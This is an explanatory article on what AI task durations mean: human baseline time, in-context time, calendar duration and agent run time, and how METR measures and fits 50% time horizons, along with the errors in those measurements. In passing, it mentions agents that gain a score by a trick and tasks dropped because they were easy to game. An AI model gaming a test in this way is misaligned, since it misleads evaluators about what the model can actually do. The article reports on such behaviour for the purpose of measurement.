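# Human baseline time, real work duration and agent run time: what a "multi-day" AI task means

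## What are the four durations, and why do they differ for the same task?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a loop that feeds each result back to the model, so it can take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Companies, researchers and journalists often describe what agents can do in units of time, saying that an agent can do "a day of work" or will soon handle "week-long tasks". Such phrases can refer to the time a skilled outsider would need for the task, the time someone who knows the project would need, the calendar time until somebody accepts the result, or the time the agent itself spends running. For the same task, the longest can be several hundred times the shortest.

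Most of the published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI models. The best-known work on task length comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the same tasks as the agents, and records how long the baseliners take.

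### One bug, four durations

The following example and its figures are invented. A software library that exports spreadsheets drops the last row of some files, and a user reports the bug.

A contractor who has never seen the library fixes the bug in ten hours, much of it spent installing the software, finding the code that writes the files and working out how the project runs its tests. Ten hours is the *baseline time*, which an evaluator assigns to a benchmark task from baseliners' attempts or, where these are missing, from an estimate. The contractor is experienced but new to the project. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that set out METR's method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put their baseliners' relevant experience at about five years on average.

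The library's maintainer fixes the same bug in one hour. This is the *in-context time*, the working time of someone who already knows the project, its code and its people. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs in the same package, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. "Low-context" and "high-context" refer only to this knowledge, so the contractor may well be the better programmer. On a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

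The *calendar duration* is the time from the start of the work to its acceptance. The maintainer starts on a Tuesday morning and proposes a fix within the hour. The colleague who has to review it is away until Friday, and the change goes into the library after the weekend, on Monday morning. The calendar duration is six days, or 144 hours, for one hour of the maintainer's work. Delays also lengthen METR's own testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory take about a day. But the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check the runs in which an agent may have gained its score by a trick.

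An agent given the same bug report produces a working fix in 25 minutes. This is its *run time*, the time that elapses while it executes the task. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing the code in one go and looking up less. METR gives no exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up. If four agents attempt the bug side by side, the run time is still 25 minutes, but the *agent-hours*, the total run time of all four, come to an hour and 40 minutes.

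So the agent's owner could truthfully report ten hours of work, one hour, or 25 minutes. If the agent's fix goes through the same review as the maintainer's, it saves only 35 minutes at the start of a six-day process.

A long run also doesn't show that the task was hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that *required* length and *realized* length can differ, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In the paper's running example, an agent takes 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, change anything outside. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested run time separately by telling agents how long to work, with requests from about a minute to several days. They concluded that an agent able to complete a task may still be unable to work for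 the time requested.

### The 50% time horizon

METR summarizes an agent's results as a *50% time horizon*, the baseline time of tasks that METR predicts the agent will succeed at half the time. METR makes this prediction by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be a quarter to a sixth as long.

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have about a 50% chance of fixing a bug like the one in the example. The horizon doesn't include the agent's 25 minutes or the maintainer's hour. The 50% applies across tasks of similar length, so the agent may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR illustrates this with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent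 always succeeded on around a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining tasks.

METR says on its measurements page that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the AI spends on it. Many readers have mistaken it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. One of the paper's main authors corrected the same mistake at the top of a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, and described the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" here means work in which one step follows another, not hours added up across a team.

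METR's original wording probably added to the confusion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the paper, proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and "length" is easily mistaken for the agent's running time. David Rein, a co-author, clarified in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that the lengths are the times that the tasks take people. But the confusion has lasted, and in November 2026 MIT Technology Review was still describing METR's chart as often misinterpreted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

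Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR notes as a limitation that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the method to tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

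### Where the idea came from

Ranking AI by human time is older than METR's measurements. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project traces the discussion of horizons back to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, the earliest treatment the group knows of. Cotra, however, used "effective horizon length" to estimate the cost of training. The term meant the amount of data, in seconds of subjective experience, that a model must process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Kwa and colleagues also credit Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, in which they see similar concepts.

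The direct precursor is a short post by Richard Ngo, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if most experts, allowed a time t for each task, would do worse than the system on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup and writing a new operating system. Ngo thought the systems of the time were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

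Ngo deliberately set aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he thought the hard part was being able to do a task at all. The scale still excludes run time.

METR turned the scale into a measurement in March 2025. It replaced "most cognitive tasks" with a suite of 170 tasks, largely from software and research, and "beats most experts" with a 50% chance of success. These conditions are weaker, and Kwa and colleagues say explicitly that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks would not necessarily be a one-month AGI in Ngo's sense.

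### What METR counts as one task

For a horizon in hours to make sense, METR requires each task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By this definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Searching a ten-million-word text for particular items isn't a single long task either. In both cases, many people or copies of an AI could work on the pieces independently. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand.

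The rule matters for agents because they can produce a lot of activity on short tasks. Runs on Vending-Bench, a benchmark that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), yet each decision is simple. If a thousand agents each solved a one-hour problem in five minutes, they would use 83 agent-hours and replace a thousand hours of human labour, but their success would be evidence only about one-hour tasks.

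It is less clear whether the rule holds for very long work. Ngo argued that projects that take people more than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be broken into subtasks that do not require an overview of the whole. If so, the longest human projects are to some extent bundles of shorter tasks, and their total hours overstate the horizon an AI would need to do them. But finding the right way to break up a project may itself be a long task.

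### Hours in a day, a week and a month

Baseline time and in-context time count hours of work. Calendar duration and run time count hours on the clock. The same everyday word has a different value on each side:

| Phrase | Working hours | Clock hours |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 8 | 24 |
| Three days | 24 | 72 |
| One week | 40 | 168 |
| One month | 167 | about 730 |
| One year | 2,000 | 8,760 |

A "three-day task" on a benchmark is one that takes a person 24 hours of work, or three eight-hour days. An agent that "ran for three days" without a break was executing for 72 hours, three times as long. For a month, the factor is more than four. These gaps come only from how the days are counted, and are separate from any difference in how fast the agent is or how well the person knows the project.

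The 167-hour month is METR's convention. Kwa and colleagues adopted it for a fair comparison, because people cannot work around the clock, and it is consistent with the 2,000-hour working year they use elsewhere to convert an engineer's salary into an hourly rate. They chose one month as their milestone partly because that is roughly when new employees begin to complete their onboarding and become useful, so an AI that can handle a month-long task might be able to acquire context on a project as a new colleague does. A calendar week has 168 hours, so an agent left running for a week accumulates about the same number of hours as a work month, but this does not mean it has done a month's work.

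Researchers often state horizons in hours, which removes one ambiguity but can create another. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls a forecast that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Those 24 hours are three eight-hour working days, though a reader could mistake them for one day. In May 2026, METR marked its measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, as unreliable with the tasks it then had, so most horizons that could be called "multi-day" in baseline time were beyond that limit. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

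## How is the human time for a benchmark task measured?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues described how METR times its baseliners, and METR's newer measurements still follow this procedure with some changes.

### The tasks

The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper came from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock-trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip. Each task has written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result, so METR can score people and agents the same way.

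RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning. In one, the participant gets a language model with scrambled internal word representations and has to restore as much of its performance as possible. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four. METR wrote these to measure early models such as GPT-2 as well, which could not complete longer tasks.

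### The baseliners and their instructions

In the AXRP interview, David Rein of METR said that timing random people off the street would not be very informative, because they don't do this kind of work. METR wants people who might plausibly meet such a task in their jobs. *Bounty*, an early call for tasks, describes the right person for programming tasks as a "decent engineer" who is paid $100 to $200 an hour and knows the programming language and the usual tools. This person should not have written the code in question or be an expert in the component with the bug.

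Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but METR did not require credentials. According to its recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, applicants did a paid sample task lasting 15 minutes to eight hours, and METR judged them on the result. METR's staff then match people to tasks by hand. Rein said they sometimes misjudge the match, for instance when a baseliner turns out never to have used a tool the whole task depends on.

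The baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. On HCAST tasks they also work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to check for cheating. They were allowed to use the internet but not language models. If a task has a graded score, METR gives the baseliner a target, and an agent has to reach the same target to pass.

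The notice offered $100 an hour plus two bonuses based on the average time baseliners took on the task. Anyone who succeeded received $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest successful person received another $100 for each hour of it. On a task with a four-hour average, the fastest successful person, finishing in three hours, would have earned $300 in wages and $600 in bonuses.

Such bonuses encourage people to hurry, probably more than most would in an ordinary job. They also make it costly to persist with a task that is going badly. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more.

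### When the clock runs

Baseliners may take breaks whenever they like, and the clock stops when they do. It runs while they read instructions and look things up. Kwa and colleagues watched and annotated recordings of 50 baselines to see how much time this took. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute task" may therefore contain only a few minutes of work on the problem itself. This may partly explain why 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ so little in difficulty for AI in Fithian's analysis.

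Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. METR had designed the tasks to need little background, and a professional would be expected to know this information or find it quickly. A language model often knows it already. Fifty recordings are too few to establish whether the share is similar on long tasks, but if it is, an eight-hour baseline includes two hours of recall and searching that an agent could largely skip.

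Waiting for machines matters most in machine learning, where a researcher can have nothing to do for hours while a model trains. METR's *Quality Assurance* tells testers, who try out new tasks to find faults, to pause the timer whenever a long-running program blocks their progress. The notice for paid baseliners has no such exception. It counts all their time except breaks, and leaves open whether they could take a break during a long wait. Some baseline times may therefore include machine time that a tester would have left out.

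METR fixed the human time for RE-Bench tasks at eight hours. Baseliners had that long to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for between seven and nine hours. Unlike HCAST baseliners, RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the score an agent needs to pass.

METR timed the SWAA tasks differently because its usual setup adds anything from a few seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement, far too much for a task that may take two seconds. METR employees did these tasks in a purpose-built web application. Its timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer. Three or four people did each task, and METR dropped any task that more than one of them failed, which reduced the set from 71 to 66.

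### Which attempts count

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded, as did 236 of the 249 on SWAA. SWAA attempts last seconds, so almost all the hours come from the longer suites, at about four and a half hours per attempt. An appendix to the paper gives the 286 successes as out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, presumably because RE-Bench had no pass mark in advance. METR's contractors would then have succeeded in about 62% of their HCAST attempts, compared with 51% for both suites together.

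METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's human time. Including them would be expensive because it would take many attempts per task to work out how the chance of success grows with the time spent. Failures are also hard to interpret, since the baseliner may have lacked a particular skill, been interrupted, become bored or followed the incentive to quit. Rein told AXRP that a success shows that someone can do the task in the recorded time, while a failure is much less conclusive.

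The drawback is that people who succeed tend to be fast. The paper's example is a task that requires guessing, where the successful attempts are the lucky ones and their times are too short. The effect is greatest on the longest tasks, where often more than half of the people who tried failed. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR also usually stopped baseliners at eight hours, so a person who needed twelve would rarely have been counted as a success.

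One could instead treat a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, as medical researchers do with patients who leave a trial before it ends. Rein thought this would need more attempts per task than METR had. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures anyway and obtained longer horizons for the AI models.

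METR's method for measuring agents gives the human baseliners a time horizon of about 1.5 hours. One would expect around eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because so many of the failures came from the payment scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with an AI's horizon.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a more basic objection to counting only those who can do a task. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple kind of differential equation may need about as long, although far fewer people can do it. Measured by human time, the two tasks are equally hard. Rein agreed that the method leaves out expertise and said that METR wants this. Other benchmarks already test for rare knowledge, and models do well on many of them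 while still failing at mundane work with many steps. The time that competent people take might better reflect the number of actions a task requires, though Rein called this speculative. So a "two-hour task" may be one that only a specialist can do, and the two hours don't include the specialist's years of training.

### One time from several

When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. Suppose three baseliners succeed after 2, 4 and 16 hours, and a fourth gives up after 8. METR ignores the fourth attempt, multiplies the other three times together to get 128, and takes the cube root, which gives a human time of about 5.0 hours. The ordinary arithmetic mean of the three times would be 7.3 hours.

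A single slow person affects the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. If the slowest baseliner had needed 32 hours instead of 16, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 7.3 to 12.7 hours, but the geometric mean only from 5.0 to 6.3. METR prefers the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve and a few people take several times as long as the rest. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the agents' success better than the arithmetic mean.

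Someone planning a budget has good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, because hiring those three people costs an average of 22 hours of wages each, not 15. METR estimated in its January notes on the method's limits that using the arithmetic mean would raise the average times by about 25%. The two means are the same for a task with only one successful baseline.

### Tasks that nobody finished under baseline conditions

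Kwa and colleagues count 169 tasks, of which 148 had human baselines. Researchers estimated the time for the other 21, all in HCAST, from similar tasks with successful baselines and from how long testers had taken.

Testers work under different conditions from baseliners. METR encourages them to use AI tools and tells them to work at a normal pace, over several days if they like. If a task is too long to test in full, METR allows a shortened test. The tester reads the instructions, explores the material, perhaps works through part of the task with hints, and then estimates how long the whole task would take.

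The contributor who wrote about METR's cut-off had built a task that no baseliner completed. Its human time came mainly from the number of hours one tester reported. Rein mentioned another task that, as far as he remembered, METR had no baseline for. In that task, the participant has to find two inputs that give the same output in an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files.

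### From human times to a horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR gives the tasks to an agent, several times each, and records every attempt as a pass or a failure. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times per agent. They then fitted this formula to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- *t* is the human time for the task.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
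- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- *p* is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.

If a task's human time t equals the agent's horizon h, the two logarithms cancel and the success probability is σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. For other tasks, the probability depends on t and h only through their ratio.

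For a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, log h − log t is −log 4, or about −1.39 in natural logarithms. With a slope (β) of 1, the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The actual slopes are a little lower. METR shows in a more technical account of the model that the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 2025 paper found that the 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, which puts β between about 1 and 0.77 and the agent's chance on this task between about 20% and 25%.

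METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which looks inconsistent with this. The figures agree if METR used logarithms to base 2 there, so that the slope applies to each doubling of the task's length. For an agent with a horizon of ten hours, a slope of 0.6 per doubling gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
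|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 77% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The agent has almost a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working week, and it fails almost a quarter of the time at tasks that take a person two and a half hours. The last row is an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours when it published its account of the model.

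METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. It weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so four variants of the same puzzle together count as two tasks.

The method is adapted from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for educational tests that normally estimates a question's difficulty from people's scores on it. METR instead uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty and treats it as exactly known, so any error common to all the human times carries over to the horizon. If METR had used arithmetic means and every human time had come out 25% longer, every horizon would also be 25% longer, even though the agents were no better.

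The shape of the curve also affects the result. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, and because there are few long tasks to constrain it, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer human time. METR tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This reduced the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

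The same month, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep slopes that had flattened all the curves. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would shorten them by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave all models the same slope. These changes stay within METR's very wide margins of error, but they can reduce a horizon from a day and a half of work to one day.

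### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, generally because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to pass with a trick. It also revised 53 others, changing the human time for 26 of them. The new suite has 157 tasks from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench.

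METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Human Agent* describes Inspect's mode for human baselines, in which people work in the same environment as the AI and have the same scoring program. They type commands to start and stop the task clock, and Inspect records their sessions by default.

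Changing the tasks changed the horizons measured for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software. Because horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated pace of progress since 2023 also increased.

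The larger suite narrowed the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Much of the improvement came from long tasks. The suite had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, but only five of these had a human baseline, down from six, so METR relied on estimated times for the other 26. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even this suite was nearly too easy for the best models within a month of its release. METR needed still longer tasks, which are harder to baseline because they cost more, need rarer specialists and end in failure more often.

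## How far off can the benchmark's human times be?

METR publishes a wide 95% confidence interval with each horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the set of tasks at random many times and recalculating the horizon for each draw. METR's January notes say their author had "no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

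The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. It doesn't cover errors in the human times, because METR enters these as exact numbers. In a re-analysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler treats the human times as uncertain and calculates how that uncertainty affects the horizons.

### The errors and their sizes

Leaving out failed attempts makes the human times, and therefore the horizons, too short. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

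Whether this correction is right depends on why people failed. Counting six hours of struggle by someone who had never used the main tool would overstate the human time. But someone who gave up after an hour because they saw many more hours of work ahead might have needed far longer than the people who kept going, so the correction may be too small.

METR also has few baselines for each task. ErnestScribbler's figures imply that one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.3, so a task with a single successful baseline could easily have a human time that is double or half what it should be. With three successes, the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.6. If 30 tasks had one baseline each and their errors were independent, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the average off by about 16%. Having few baselines therefore matters less for results across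 many tasks than for a single task's time. METR found that adding random noise to the baseline times hardly changed its results, and in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%.

Random errors distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent can do every task that takes a human less than 10 hours and none that takes longer. If the human times are noisy, some tasks listed at 5 hours actually take 15, and the agent fails them. Others listed at 20 hours actually take 8, and the agent passes. The fitted curve then slopes gently where it should drop sharply. The 50% horizon may stay near 10 hours, but the 80% horizon comes out much too short.

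The effect of incentives is harder to quantify. METR's bonuses encourage people to hurry and to quit, and both probably shorten the human times and therefore the time horizons. To measure the effect, METR would need a second group of similar people to do the same tasks for a flat wage.

The baseliners' skill has the opposite effect if the comparison is with the best engineers. METR says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, so an eight-hour task in the suite might take one of them five or six hours. On its measurements page, METR says its times are probably too long for experts in general, because baseliners have much less context than people who do equivalent work in their jobs. In the January notes, METR says different conventions for human times, including the choice of baseliners, could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

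The largest errors in individual tasks probably come from estimates used in place of measurements. Alexander Barry, who has written for METR on its statistical model, recalled being told that for some tasks with both an estimate and baseliners' times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured average. Barry was not certain of this figure. If it is typical, two in five tasks with an estimate of 12 hours would take less than four hours or more than 36. These errors cancel out only if the estimators don't share a tendency to guess too high or too low.

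ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. Every horizon would then be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the corrections would change it roughly as follows:

| Change to the human times | The 12-hour horizon becomes |
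|---|---|
| Count failed attempts | 15 to 18 hours |
| Average the successful times with the arithmetic mean | 15 hours |
| Lengthen every time by a factor of 2.3 | 28 hours |
| Shorten every time by a factor of 2.3 | 5 hours |

The last two rows are a stress test, not an estimate of the actual error. They show that a shared error of plausible size could change a figure of a day and a half of work to three and a half days, or to less than one day.

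### Why the doubling time is more reliable

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

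An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time only slightly, because the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths. METR gives the range as roughly a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks but become gradually too long, reaching twice the true time for the longest. The true range is then 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is only about 8% longer than the measured one.

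The same error matters much more over a short stretch of the trend. Suppose the time horizon rises from four hours to 16 over a series of models, which means it doubled twice. If the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, it doubled only once, and progress was half as fast as it seemed. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated times could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

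ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and the published data can't rule this out. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks. The horizons of recent models would then be too short compared with those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

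Choices in the statistical analysis can also affect new models more than old ones. METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as the best models passed more of the suite. For example, the mistake in its fitting procedure had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones.

The choice of tasks seems to affect horizon estimates about as much as METR's intervals suggest. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals.

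### Does longer mean harder?

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, it would still be unclear what they measure. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in their October 2026 paper. They modeled how difficulty rises with human time using a spline, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. In one version of their model, each task also has its own difficulty, which they inferred from the results of all the AIs that attempted it.

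The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that the extra flexibility wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from a curve fitted to the other four. Their models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. But for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be certain, and the evidence comes mainly from all of them together.

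An increase from 2 minutes to 30 is a factor of 15, or almost four doublings. A model can cross this stretch with a small gain in ability, which will look like a large one on a chart of horizons. The flat stretch also makes the horizons of models within it hard to estimate precisely. For six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The different methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, so the finding barely changes horizon estimates of several hours.

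Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a measure of difficulty should have. Predictiveness means that a task's human time helps predict whether an AI will succeed at it. Comparability means that the same multiple of human time represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Across METR's software tasks overall, human time predicts AI success well. The exception is the flat stretch, which also undermines comparability.

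In other kinds of work, human time can fail to predict a model's success at all. When METR applied its method to other benchmarks in 2025, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The average slope on METR's own tasks corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. Human time poorly predicted success on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 paper by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found it was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In its January notes, METR mentions a related puzzle from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs with prices attached. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate.

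Even on METR's tasks, human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model. If an agent's chance of success depended only on human time, and its repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one agent at one task would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, so the all-or-nothing results that METR described for GPT-5 are common across models.

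Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly from all its successes and failures, without converting the result into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own method did. METR's chart may therefore accurately show how fast ability has grown, even where the hours on its axis are wrong. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether AI is improving steadily, but it is less help in judging whether an agent can do a two-day job, which depends on the hours.

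### Scoring people as if they were models

METR's data also make it possible to score people the same way as the AIs. Each baseliner's attempt counts as a pass or a failure, as if all the baseliners were runs of a single model, and the same formula gives a 50% horizon for humans. The result is about 1.5 hours, which METR considers too low. Taken literally, it would mean that GPT-5, with a horizon of more than two hours in 2025, was already better at these tasks than the professionals who had set the human times.

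Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in about eight hours, one leaves after an hour for a task that pays better, and one fails because they don't know a tool the task requires. METR records a human time of eight hours, from the two who finished, and a human success rate of 50%. But the person who left may have been able to do the task. An agent has no such reason to leave, and METR lets it continue until it reaches a limit on time or tokens. The human failures therefore include many decisions to stop, whereas agents mostly fail because they can't solve the problem.

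One proposal would still use these human results in place of the fixed 50% threshold. It defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one, so the AI is more reliable than the baseliners only on shorter tasks. The rationale is that people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so there is no obvious reason to demand 50% success from an AI on month-long tasks if people wouldn't reach it. By the proposal's calculation, METR's human curve implies a success rate of only about 3% on tasks of that length.

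Setting METR's formula for the AI equal to the same formula for people gives the crossing point t*:

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

Here h_A and h_H are the 50% horizons of the AI and of people, and β_A and β_H are the slopes of their curves. The difference between the slopes is in the denominator, so the crossing point rises sharply as the slopes approach each other.

Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of the task's length, and an AI has a horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.9. Their success curves cross at 12 hours, where both succeed about 14% of the time. If a new AI has the same 3-hour horizon but a slope of 0.7, its curve crosses the human one at 192 hours. If better-paid baseliners would have had a horizon of 3 hours instead of 1.5, with the same slope, both AIs' curves would cross the human one at 3 hours.

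The real figures are just as unstable. For GPT-5, the crossing point was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon at the time. On this measure, the horizons of leading models had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months on METR's. For Claude Opus 4.5, the slope had almost reached the human slope, and the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years. The proposal warns against taking this figure literally. With a stronger human baseline, in which people succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the crossing point fell to 36 minutes.

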